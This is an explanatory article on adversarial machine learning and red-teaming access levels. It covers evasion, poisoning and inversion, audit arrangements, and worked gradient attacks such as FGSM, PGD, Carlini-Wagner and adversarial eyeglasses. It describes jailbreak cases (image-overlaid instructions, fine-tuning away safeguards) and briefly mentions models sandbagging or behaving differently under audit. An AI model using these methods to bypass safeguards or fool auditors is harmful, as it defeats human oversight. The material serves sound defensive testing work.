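# White-box and black-box attacks on AI systems, and which attacks a red team should run

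## Attack types and levels of access

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. Examples of attacks include padding a spam message with harmless words to get it past a filter, and putting stickers on a road sign to make a self-driving car misread it. A red team carries out such attacks with the owner's permission, to find a system's weaknesses before someone hostile does.

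*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a common vocabulary for the field. It covers attacks that exploit a model's dependence on statistics and data, but not break-ins to the computers that run the model, which it leaves to ordinary cybersecurity. According to the report, owners have to test their models because nobody has security proofs for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, whereas cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. Developers adopt most defenses because they appear to work, and a new attack can show them to be ineffective.

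### How a model learns and answers

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. To train a spam filter, developers collect emails, label each one "spam" or "legitimate", and run an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the filter's answers match the labels as closely as possible. The loss is a number that measures the mismatch. For a neural network, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which is a list of how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many times. After training, developers deploy the filter on new, unlabeled emails. Some deployed systems keep retraining on what users send them, so attackers may be able to influence the weights through what they send.

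Suppose a toy spam filter adds 3 points if a message contains "pills" and 2 for "free", subtracts 1.5 for "meeting" and 1 for "invoice", and blocks any message that totals more than 3. The four point values are the weights, the total is the score, and the label is the verdict the user sees, "spam" or "legitimate". A message with "free" and "pills" scores 5, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 3.5, and adding "invoice" as well lowers it to 2.5, so the filter lets the message through.

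Gradients can be calculated for inputs as well as weights. An input gradient measures how much the score changes when each part of the input changes. In the toy filter, it consists of the four weights, so anyone who has them can find the best word to add. In a neural network, the gradient varies from one input to the next, but anyone who has the weights can calculate it with the same method used to train the model.

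### Knowledge, capability and goal

What an attacker knows, what an attacker can change and what an attacker wants are separate matters, and descriptions of attacks often run them together. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field's first decade, keep them apart by writing an attack as an optimization problem:

maximize A(D′, θ), choosing D′ from Φ(D)

Here D is what the attacker starts with, such as a spam message, and D′ is an altered version of it. The attacker's knowledge is θ, Φ(D) is the set of alterations the attacker can make, and A measures how well the altered version serves the attacker's goal. A spammer who obtains the filter's weights gains knowledge (θ) but can still make only the same alterations (Φ).

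Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features (the properties of an input that the model takes into account), the learning algorithm with its loss, and the trained weights. Vassilev and colleagues list six entries for an attacker's capabilities. The first five are control over the training data, the model's weights, the source code of the training algorithm and the inputs that reach the deployed model, and query access, which means sending inputs and receiving answers. The sixth, the "label limit", describes attackers who can add training examples but cannot choose the labels. For generative AI (systems that produce text or images), they add control over resources that the system reads while it works, such as web pages.

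Practical constraints further limit what an attacker can do. A malware author, for example, can alter a malicious program to evade a detector, but the altered program must still do its damage.

An attacker's ability to see a model's weights is separate from the ability to change the model. Anyone who downloads an openly released model has its weights, but editing that copy does not change the copy on a company's server. Anyone can also send mail to a Gmail address, which may influence what the spam filter learns, without seeing the filter's weights.

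Attacks also differ in their goals. An integrity violation makes the system produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker. An availability breakdown deprives other users of the service by slowing the model down or making it so unreliable that people stop using it. A privacy compromise exposes confidential information about the training data or the model. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs.

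Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and the figure is meaningless unless they state that goal. Even the word "targeted" has more than one meaning. Vassilev and colleagues call an altered input targeted when the attacker picks the particular wrong answer that the model should give. Biggio and Roli use the word for attacks on particular inputs or victims, whatever the wrong answer is.

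### White-box, gray-box and black-box attacks

Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts) and the hyperparameters (settings that developers choose rather than train). The attacker also knows the defenses, so the definition includes adaptive attacks, which the attacker has redesigned to counter the specific defense under test. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and works with the inputs and outputs available to an ordinary user. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. They might know the architecture but not the weights, or might have data resembling the training data.

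White-box attacks show what a worst-case adversary could do, while black-box attacks are closer to what most outsiders can do. How much access testers should have is a separate dispute.

The categories overlap. In their general definitions, Vassilev and colleagues classify an attacker who has the weights but not the training data as gray-box, but for attacks that alter inputs, they define white-box access as requiring only the architecture and the weights. Someone who has downloaded an open model could fit either category. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) applies the same three terms to people who investigate a system after an incident. Its typical gray-box investigator is a company that deploys another firm's model and has the logs, the prompts and the documents that the model retrieves, but not the weights. The paper treats the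 terms as shorthand because real access tends to be partial, such as weights without training data, or logs without the developer's standing instructions to the model. A tester's report is therefore clearer if it lists what the tester had access to instead of relying on one of these labels.

Even a black-box attacker always knows something about the target. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that watches programs as they run. Adding code that never executes has no effect on this detector, so an attacker has to know at least roughly what it looks at. Similarly, someone attacking an animal classifier can guess that it was trained on pictures of animals.

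How much a black-box attacker learns from each query depends on what the system returns. With score access, the attacker gets probabilities or other numerical scores, while label-only access gives only the system's final answer. Vassilev and colleagues call the corresponding attacks score-based and decision-based. In the toy filter, an attacker with score access who adds "meeting" sees the total drop from 5 to 3.5 and learns how much the word helps. Repeating this for other words gives an estimate of the gradient without access to the filter's internals. An attacker with label-only access sees "spam" both before and after the change, and learns something definite only when the total crosses 3. Similarly, some services built on language models return the probabilities of the words they generate, while others return only the text.

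Attackers who start with limited access can also work around it. They can train a surrogate model, a stand-in that they own, and attack it with full knowledge. The attack may then transfer, meaning that it also succeeds against the real target. They can also use model extraction, which copies a model's parameters or behavior by querying it. Vassilev and colleagues note that extraction is often a step toward another attack, since an attacker who has recovered the weights can use the stronger white-box attacks.

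### Three classic attacks

Putting stickers on the road sign is a perturbed-input attack, which security researchers also call evasion. The attacker alters the input to a deployed model without changing the model itself. An altered input that the model gets wrong is called an adversarial example. Here, a driver still sees a stop sign, but the car's vision system may report a speed limit.

Poisoning corrupts the training data, or the model itself, so that the trained model misbehaves. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how to ruin SpamBayes, a popular spam filter, by sending emails that each contained an entire dictionary. The recipient correctly marks these emails as spam, so the filter learns to treat everyday words as signs of spam and starts to misfile legitimate mail. With 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000, accuracy fell so far that most users would have gained nothing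 from keeping the filter on. These emails were only about 1% of the messages, but each was enormous. At 2% of the messages, the attack emails held more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

Model inversion reconstructs features of the training data from a trained model. For example, an office door might open when a camera recognizes an employee, using a model that returns a score for each name on the staff list. An attacker can start with a meaningless image and adjust it repeatedly to raise the score for one name. The result may look like that employee, but Vassilev and colleagues describe inversion as producing images similar to those in the training set, without directly reconstructing them. In a related attack, membership inference, the attacker tries to learn only whether a particular record was in the training data. This can reveal a person's diagnosis if the data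 came from a study of patients with a rare disease.

Poisoning usually happens during training, while perturbed inputs and model inversion are usually used after deployment. A backdoor attack involves both stages. The attacker first plants behavior in the model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, then later supplies that trigger. Training can also continue after release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, launched in 2016, learned from Twitter users in real time, and the company withdrew it after less than a day because users had taught it to misbehave.

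None of the three methods is tied to one level of access:

| Attack | With much inside knowledge | With little inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed input | Calculate from the weights which parts of the input to change | Send variants and watch the scores or labels |
| Poisoning | Optimize the added examples against the known model and data | Add training examples with wrong labels |
| Model inversion | Work backward from the weights | Work backward from answers to queries |

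Nelson and colleagues tested essentially the same poisoning method at both ends of the scale of attacker knowledge. The dictionary attacker may know nothing about the victim beyond the language of the emails. The "focused" attacker knows something about one particular message, such as a rival company's bid for a contract, and sends spam containing words the bid is likely to contain. In a test on 20 target emails, guessing 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. Vassilev and colleagues classify this work as white-box poisoning because, they say, the attackers knew the algorithm, the features and the training data. That label fits the dictionary attack poorly, since the attack depends on how the filter learns but doesn't require seeing the victim's mail.

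### From spam filters to neural networks

Vassilev and colleagues trace early work on evasion back to 1988, but the field took shape around spam in 2004. Early that year John Graham-Cumming, who wrote a spam filter, described sending himself 10,000 copies of one message, each with some random words added. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter that learned which words worked best, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004). This would now be called a label-only attack. A programmer objected that Graham-Cumming could have skipped the 10,000 emails and taken words from his own public web pages and posts. Graham-Cumming replied in *spam classification breaker* (2004), a mailing-list post, that he had tried this too and found it less effective, though around 40% of the uncommon words he found near his email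 address counted strongly as signs of legitimate mail.

That August, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, started from the opposite assumption, treating spam filtering as a game in which each side knows all of the other's parameters. They calculated which changes would get a message through with the least effort, but conceded that real opponents would seldom know so much. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption unrealistic and let their attacker learn only whether the filter blocked each message. Their method starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and changes the first into the second one feature at a time until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight. If the filter uses continuous features, further queries then reveal the approximate weights of the rest.

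These early targets were linear filters, which add up weighted features as the toy filter does. Many researchers hoped that more complicated, nonlinear models would resist attack. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious examples. They credited this to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack failed because it was suited to linear models.

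In 2013, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to evade nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, and showed that attacks built on a surrogate model often transferred to the target. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently reached a similar method while trying to understand what image-recognition networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's answer. They expected objects or backgrounds to change visibly, but the changes they found were almost too faint to see. Vassilev and colleagues also date this work to 2013, while Biggio and Roli use its formal publication date of 2014. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient method to evade PDF detectors of a kind they had thought robust.

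## How much access to give the testers

The owner of a system should decide what its testers may see before anyone chooses attacks, because access determines which attacks are possible. Testers who see only verdicts cannot calculate a gradient, and even with the weights, testers cannot search the training data for corrupted examples unless they have that data too. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists the methods that each level of access allows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) does the same in more detail for outside experts who check the most capable ("frontier") models for dangerous abilities.

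### The access ladder

The two lists combine into a ladder:

| Access | What it adds for testers |
|---|---|
| Labels only | Hand-written attacks, trial-and-error search, attacks transferred from a surrogate |
| Scores | Searches that follow small changes in the score, estimates of the gradient, finer measurement of rare outputs |
| Logs, system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) and filter settings | Attacks aimed at a particular filter, tool or document store, and a record of how an attack got through |
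| Fine-tuning (further training of the finished model) | Attempts to bring out suppressed abilities or strip away safety training |
| Weights, gradients and activations (the numbers a network computes while it handles an input) | Exact gradients, attacks on the activations, inspection of what the model represents |
| Training data and code | Searches for poisoned examples, realistic poisoning trials, checks on whether leaked records are genuine |

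Besides guiding a search, scores let testers measure how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. Suppose a chatbot gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. Testers who see only its text would need about 10,000 tries to expect to see that answer once, but those who also see the probability of each word can calculate the answer's probability immediately by multiplying the probabilities of its words.

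Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the value of logs with an invented incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, so it can check whether someone planted a false document among those the assistant retrieves or inserted instructions into a prompt. Only the company that supplies the model can check whether the fine-tuning data was poisoned. A regulator who sees only outputs has to infer the cause from the assistant's behavior.

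Fine-tuning access matters because safety training can hide an ability without removing it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning a language model on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of its safeguards. Testers can use the same method to learn what a model could do if its refusals failed. Developers can also give testers a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse.

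Access is often partial, so a higher level of access does not always include the levels below it. The usual labels also overlap. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the testers' own data as gray-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as white-box.

Time limits what testers can do with their access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. Finding good fine-tuning settings can take weeks or months, as Casper and colleagues point out, so testers with a short deadline also need the developer's code and settings.

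### The case for inside access

Casper and colleagues argue that testers need access to a system's internals even if its users will only send it queries. A tester who has the weights can compute the gradient, which shows how to change every pixel of an image at once. An outsider has to estimate the gradient or attack a surrogate model instead. Researchers used openly released models to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of 2023.

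The advantage of white-box access is smaller for language models. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box methods compete well with white-box ones on these models, and that people writing prompts by hand produce some of the best attacks. But hand-written attacks and gradient methods find different weaknesses. Hand-written attacks read as ordinary language, while gradient methods often produce gibberish that no person would think of trying.

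Inside access also allows attacks that are impossible from outside. Testers can alter the model's activations directly to see whether any nearby internal state makes it misbehave. Activations vary continuously, so testers can make smaller changes than they could by swapping one word for another. A model that never misbehaves under these changes has passed a harder test than one on inputs alone. If it does misbehave, the testers still don't know whether any real input would produce that state.

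Inspecting a model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that a failure is absent, which querying it rarely does. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. Auditors could ask it thousands of questions, find no flattery, and still miss the phrasing that brings it out. It would be stronger evidence if they trained a classifier on the chatbot's activations and the classifier could not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, since a model that doesn't represent a user's politics can hardly pander to them. However, Casper and colleagues describe these tools as imperfect, and a weak classifier might miss information that is there.

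A later experiment supports that caution. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a blue team had to work out which of ten models were "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming on tests. Several techniques, including some that read the models' internals, looked promising only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging. The paper warns that this is not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked during the game.

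The remaining argument for white-box access is that it lets testers examine the worst case, which Vassilev and colleagues give as the main reason to study white-box attacks. If a system withstands attackers who know everything about it, its owner loses little protection when the weights leak. Black-box tests cannot distinguish a robust model from one whose weaknesses nobody has yet found. They also test the model and its filters together, so when a filter stops every attack, the testers don't know what the model would do if the filter failed.

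### The case for outside access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares four things a company could open to an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, or the finished model. The first three give only clues to behavior, because the same data, procedure and architecture can produce very different models. Querying the finished model produces evidence about that specific model.

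They conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access. It exposes no code or training data directly, so it poses less risk to companies' trade secrets and their users' privacy. The same test works on any model with the same kinds of input and output, even after the developer changes the architecture. Black-box tests are also cheap enough to repeat, and they let auditors try situations that have not yet arisen.

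Cen and Alur go too far when they say the results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites this case as a warning about benchmarks. A developer could likewise give auditors a better-behaved version of its model. Cen and Alur themselves list protection against manipulation as future work.

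The two papers disagree less than their arguments suggest, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always enough. How much more an auditor needs depends on the claim under test, which they write as a condition g(f) ≤ 0 on the system f. Take a hiring tool that should select two groups of applicants at similar rates:

g(f) = |selection rate in group 1 − selection rate in group 2| − η

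Here η is the largest gap allowed. An auditor can estimate both rates from a sample of applications without opening the model. For a system that must never do serious harm, the condition concerns the worst input x in some set S:

g(f) = max ℓ(f(x), x) − η, taken over every x in S

The function ℓ measures the harm done by the answer f(x). Testing a random sample of inputs gives little information about the maximum harm, because one untested input can violate the condition. Red teams mostly test claims about worst cases, and Casper and colleagues have the better argument about those claims.

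Cen and Alur also show how the burden of proof affects access. If the law presumes that a system complies until an auditor proves otherwise, its owner gains by disclosing as little as possible. If the owner has to prove compliance, it has a reason to give auditors more access.

### What real attackers do

Inside access might still be a poor use of a red team's budget if real attackers never rely on it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) found no incident stemming from adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures. The researchers then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training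 data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest by hand and found decades-old tricks, such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

This sample contained only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would have excluded any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

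Their other cases suggest why simple methods persist. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the outer ones block attacks that depend on sending many queries. Its verdicts are delayed, so a spammer may never learn which change made the difference. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. But the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the number of queries leaves out much of the time and effort an attack takes.

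In a tweet that the researchers quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that criminals need few resources for the optimization and far more to engineer a tool that produces varied attacks without obvious watermarks. AI coding agents have since made that engineering easier, so attackers' habits from 2022 may not last.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft's red team, also reports that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient methods, and sometimes better. One model usually refused to help with illegal activities when testers asked in text, but often complied when they overlaid the instructions on an image. In another operation, the team used hand-written prompts to discover an application's internal functions and generate a script that called them, then ran the script to extract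 private user data. Studying the model's gradients alone would not have revealed this attack, because it relied on the software around the model. The testers were professionals, so their experience is better evidence of which attacks work than of which ones criminals use.

More recent papers add little evidence from actual incidents. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about detecting intruders in computer networks, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it is not an independent check. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that criminals may not compute gradients, but suggests they could run much the same attack by trying random changes and keeping the best.

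There is good reason to run gradient tests even against systems whose attackers have no gradients, because the tests can help a red team find weaknesses before attackers find them by other means. A team with little time should still follow Bullwinkel and colleagues' advice to begin with simple attacks on the whole system.

### What a failed attack proves

When testers fail to break a system from outside, the system may be robust, or the testers may have run out of queries or never tried the right kind of input. Inside access makes the last two explanations less likely. Someone with a full copy of the system can run every attack an outsider could, as often as they like, plus attacks that need the weights. The best possible white-box attack is therefore at least as strong as the best possible black-box attack, so its failure would be better evidence of safety.

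Testers can run only the best attack they know how to build, which may be weaker than the best possible attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defenses that make standard gradient methods fail without making the model robust. It examines nine defenses accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference and circumvents seven of them.

The toy spam filter shows how such a defense can fool a tester. Suppose its owner replaces the point total with a bare verdict: 1 if the message scores more than 3, and 0 otherwise. For a message that scores 5, adding "meeting" leaves the verdict at 1. The gradient of the verdict is zero, so an attack that follows it makes no progress. A careless tester would report that the white-box attack failed, even though adding both "meeting" and "invoice" still gets the message through. The filter still adds up points, so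 a competent tester would attack the total instead.

That change of target is a simple adaptive attack. Before an owner treats a failed white-box attack as evidence that the defense works, the testers should explain how they adapted the attack to that defense. If trial and error succeeds where their gradient attack failed, something is wrong with the gradient attack.

### When outsiders have inside access anyway

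White-box attacks are realistic against an open-weight model because anyone can download it. Users can calculate its gradients, fine-tune away its refusals and run it without the developer's filters. Testers should do all of this before release, because the developer cannot recall the copies afterward. Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service give customers some of the same abilities without giving them the weights.

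Attackers can also steal a model's weights. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies, and suspect there are other cases the public does not know about. A thief who obtains the weights can run the model without the safeguards on the company's public service, so testing those safeguards would reveal little about the danger. Some developers place custom weights in data centers that their customers control, which gives thieves another place to steal them from. Outsiders may also gain partial inside access through model extraction.

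### Arrangements for outside auditors

According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams typically get white-box access, trusted outside auditors get gray-box access, and independent researchers get only black-box access. Companies have reason to be cautious about giving more access. Charnock and colleagues warn that even the probabilities a model returns can reveal details of its architecture, and that a leaked record of successful attacks could help criminals.

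Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce these risks. Under "de facto white-box access", auditors send their programs to the developer's servers, where the programs can use the weights but cannot copy them. Auditors might first develop these programs on a mock model. The developer must still control what the programs send back, since some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct the model. Auditors can also work on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, under contracts that penalize leaks.

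Brundage and colleagues add that the company should not be able to watch the tests, or it could learn to pass them. One option is to run the tests in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that keeps each side's secrets from the other. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues, published in January 2026, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

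| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with scores, and with filters on or off | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Gray-box access, internal documents, some training data, staff interviews | Undisclosed models, sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
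| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full access to the organization, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, as a minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January it projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027. It describes its cost figures as highly uncertain. Several of its many authors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems and could gain business from such a scheme.

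The proposal covers whole companies because a thorough audit of one model can mislead. A company may run a riskier version internally, or switch on a new tool a week after the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and want the findings to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. They also say auditors should draw an adverse conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

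Charnock and colleagues offer a simpler guide for single releases. They suggest black-box access for a minor update or a low-risk model, gray-box access for a large jump in abilities, and white-box access when the decision to release depends on the result.

### Choosing the level of access

1. Write down the claim that the test should support. Outside access may be enough for a claim about an average rate. A claim that no input will cause serious harm calls for inside access.
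2. List the likely attackers and what each could see, including through downloads, theft or bribery. Give the testers at least as much.
3. Test the deployed system from outside in every case, with its filters and tools in place.
4. Move up the ladder until the testers can examine the part of the system that worries the owner. To test a filter's backup, let them switch the filter off. To look for poisoning, give them the training data.
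5. Check that they have the time and skill to use the access. If not, extend the deadline or lend them code and staff.
6. Agree on safeguards against leaks. In the report, list what the testers saw, how long they had and which requests the owner refused.

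## Computing a perturbed input from the model's gradients

Testers who have a model's weights can use its gradients to calculate a harmful change to an input instead of searching for one by trial and error. This works well for images, sound and other inputs made of continuous numbers, which can be adjusted by small amounts. Words can't be adjusted this way, so gradient attacks on text need an extra search step.

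### The attack as an optimization

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise it:

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y), where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, θ is the set of weights, and δ is the perturbation, the list of changes to x. The limit ε (epsilon) keeps the altered image looking like the original. Image files usually store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an ε of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8.

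This limit applies to the largest single change, called the L∞ norm of δ. Other attacks limit the L2 norm, which is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed inputs, or the L0 norm, which is the number of pixels changed. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of the three norms matches human perception perfectly.

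Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest version of the attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry. The attack therefore moves every number in the input by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, and needs only one gradient calculation.

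### A classifier with three inputs

Suppose a classifier multiplies three inputs by the weights (2, −1, 0.5), adds the results together with a constant (the bias) of −1, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. For the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.8):

score = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.2

The answer is "yes", and suppose that is correct. To raise the loss, the attacker has to lower the score. The first and third weights are positive, so the attacker reduces those inputs. The second weight is negative, so the attacker increases that one. With ε = 0.1, the input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.7):

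score = 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 1 = −0.15

The answer is now "no". The change to each input lowered the score by ε times the size of its weight, for a total of 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. No other change within the limit lowers the score more, so no attack can flip the answer if ε is below 0.2 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.057.

If a classifier adds up weighted inputs, changing each input by ε can move the score by ε × m × n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. A color image 224 pixels square has 150,528 inputs. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and every input moves by one level (1/255), the score can move by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.015. An attacker who picks the direction of each change can therefore overturn the answer with changes too faint to see, while ordinary camera noise does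 no harm.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε set to a quarter of the range from black to white, the attack raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. It also worked on neural networks, including one that read all ten digits and got 89.4% of the altered images wrong.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this. The networks it examined were less linear along the direction of the attack than along random directions. Many small changes to an input can still add up to a large effect on the output, but a gradient describes a real network reliably only near the point where the attacker calculated it.

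### Taking several steps

A single large step can therefore miss. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites a test of the one-step attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The error rate stayed between about 63% and 69% as ε rose from 2 to 32 levels, so making the limit 16 times as large helped the attack little.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

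xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π pulls any number that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. In the three-input classifier, two steps of 0.05 lead to the same (0.5, 0.5, 0.7), and the projection undoes any further step. Recalculating the gradient doesn't help there because it is the same everywhere, but in a neural network the best direction changes as the input changes.

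PGD can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though a better attack exists elsewhere within the limit. Testers therefore run it from several random starting points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the runs ended at different points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better. Their experiments support this but do not rule out rare inputs with much higher loss.

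### Finding the smallest change

PGD uses a fixed limit and looks for the most damaging change within it. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer chosen by the attacker:

minimize ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the size of the perturbation. The second is a penalty that remains until the model gives the chosen answer, t:

f(x′) = max(highest score for any other answer − score for t, −κ)

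The scores are logits, the raw totals that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. The attacker sets κ to zero if a narrow lead for t is enough, or higher to make the model confident in the wrong answer. The constant c balances the two terms. The attack barely changes the image and fails if c is too small, but changes the image more than necessary if c is too large, so Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that works.

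The smallest change in straight-line length that brings the three-input classifier to the threshold for "no" alters each input in proportion to its weight. Changes of about −0.076, +0.038 and −0.019 bring the score to zero, and slightly larger changes in the same proportions flip the answer. The combined change has a length of 0.087, about half that of the sign method's change.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The usual training loss did worst because its gradient is tiny when the model is confident and grows rapidly as the attack proceeds, so no single value of c works for the whole search.

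They also round every pixel value to an integer before counting an attack as successful. A tester who skips this step may report an attack that stops working when someone saves the image.

### Surviving printing, distance and lighting

Fooling a camera is harder because printing and scanning can obscure a small perturbation. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues calculated nearly invisible changes to photographs of faces that fooled a face-recognition network every time. The changes averaged 1.7 levels per pixel, but printing and scanning them introduced an average error of 22.9 levels.

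They therefore gave up on invisible changes and put a bold pattern on a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6% of the image. To make the pattern survive, they changed the optimization in several ways:

- They optimized one pattern over a whole set of photographs of the wearer, with slightly different poses.
- At each step they shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, since real glasses move.
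- They penalized sharp differences between neighboring pixels, which cameras capture poorly.
- They printed a color chart, photographed it, and penalized colors that the printer could not reproduce.

Each pair cost about $0.22 to print. Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of networks trained to recognize them, one of which knew 10 people and the other 143. They tried both to avoid recognition and to pass as a randomly chosen person:

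| Network | Wearer | Avoided recognition | Passed as the target | Passed as the target, with a confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column assumes an operator who accepts a match only when the network is confident, as a real access-control system might. Wearer C's frames at first failed completely against the smaller network, perhaps because C was the only person in its training photographs who wore glasses. The figures for C and that network come from larger frames covering 10% of the image. All the tests took place at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, so they don't show that the glasses would work on a street. A follow-up,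 *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), produced more reliable and less conspicuous frames.

Road signs are a harder target because the camera moves. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) photographed signs at different distances, angles and light levels, then artificially varied the cropping and brightness. They looked for one perturbation that worked on average across all these images, and used a mask to confine it to small areas of the sign. To place the mask, they first ran the attack over the whole sign with a penalty that favored changing few pixels, and noted where the changes were concentrated. The final attack used black and white stickers that resembled graffiti.

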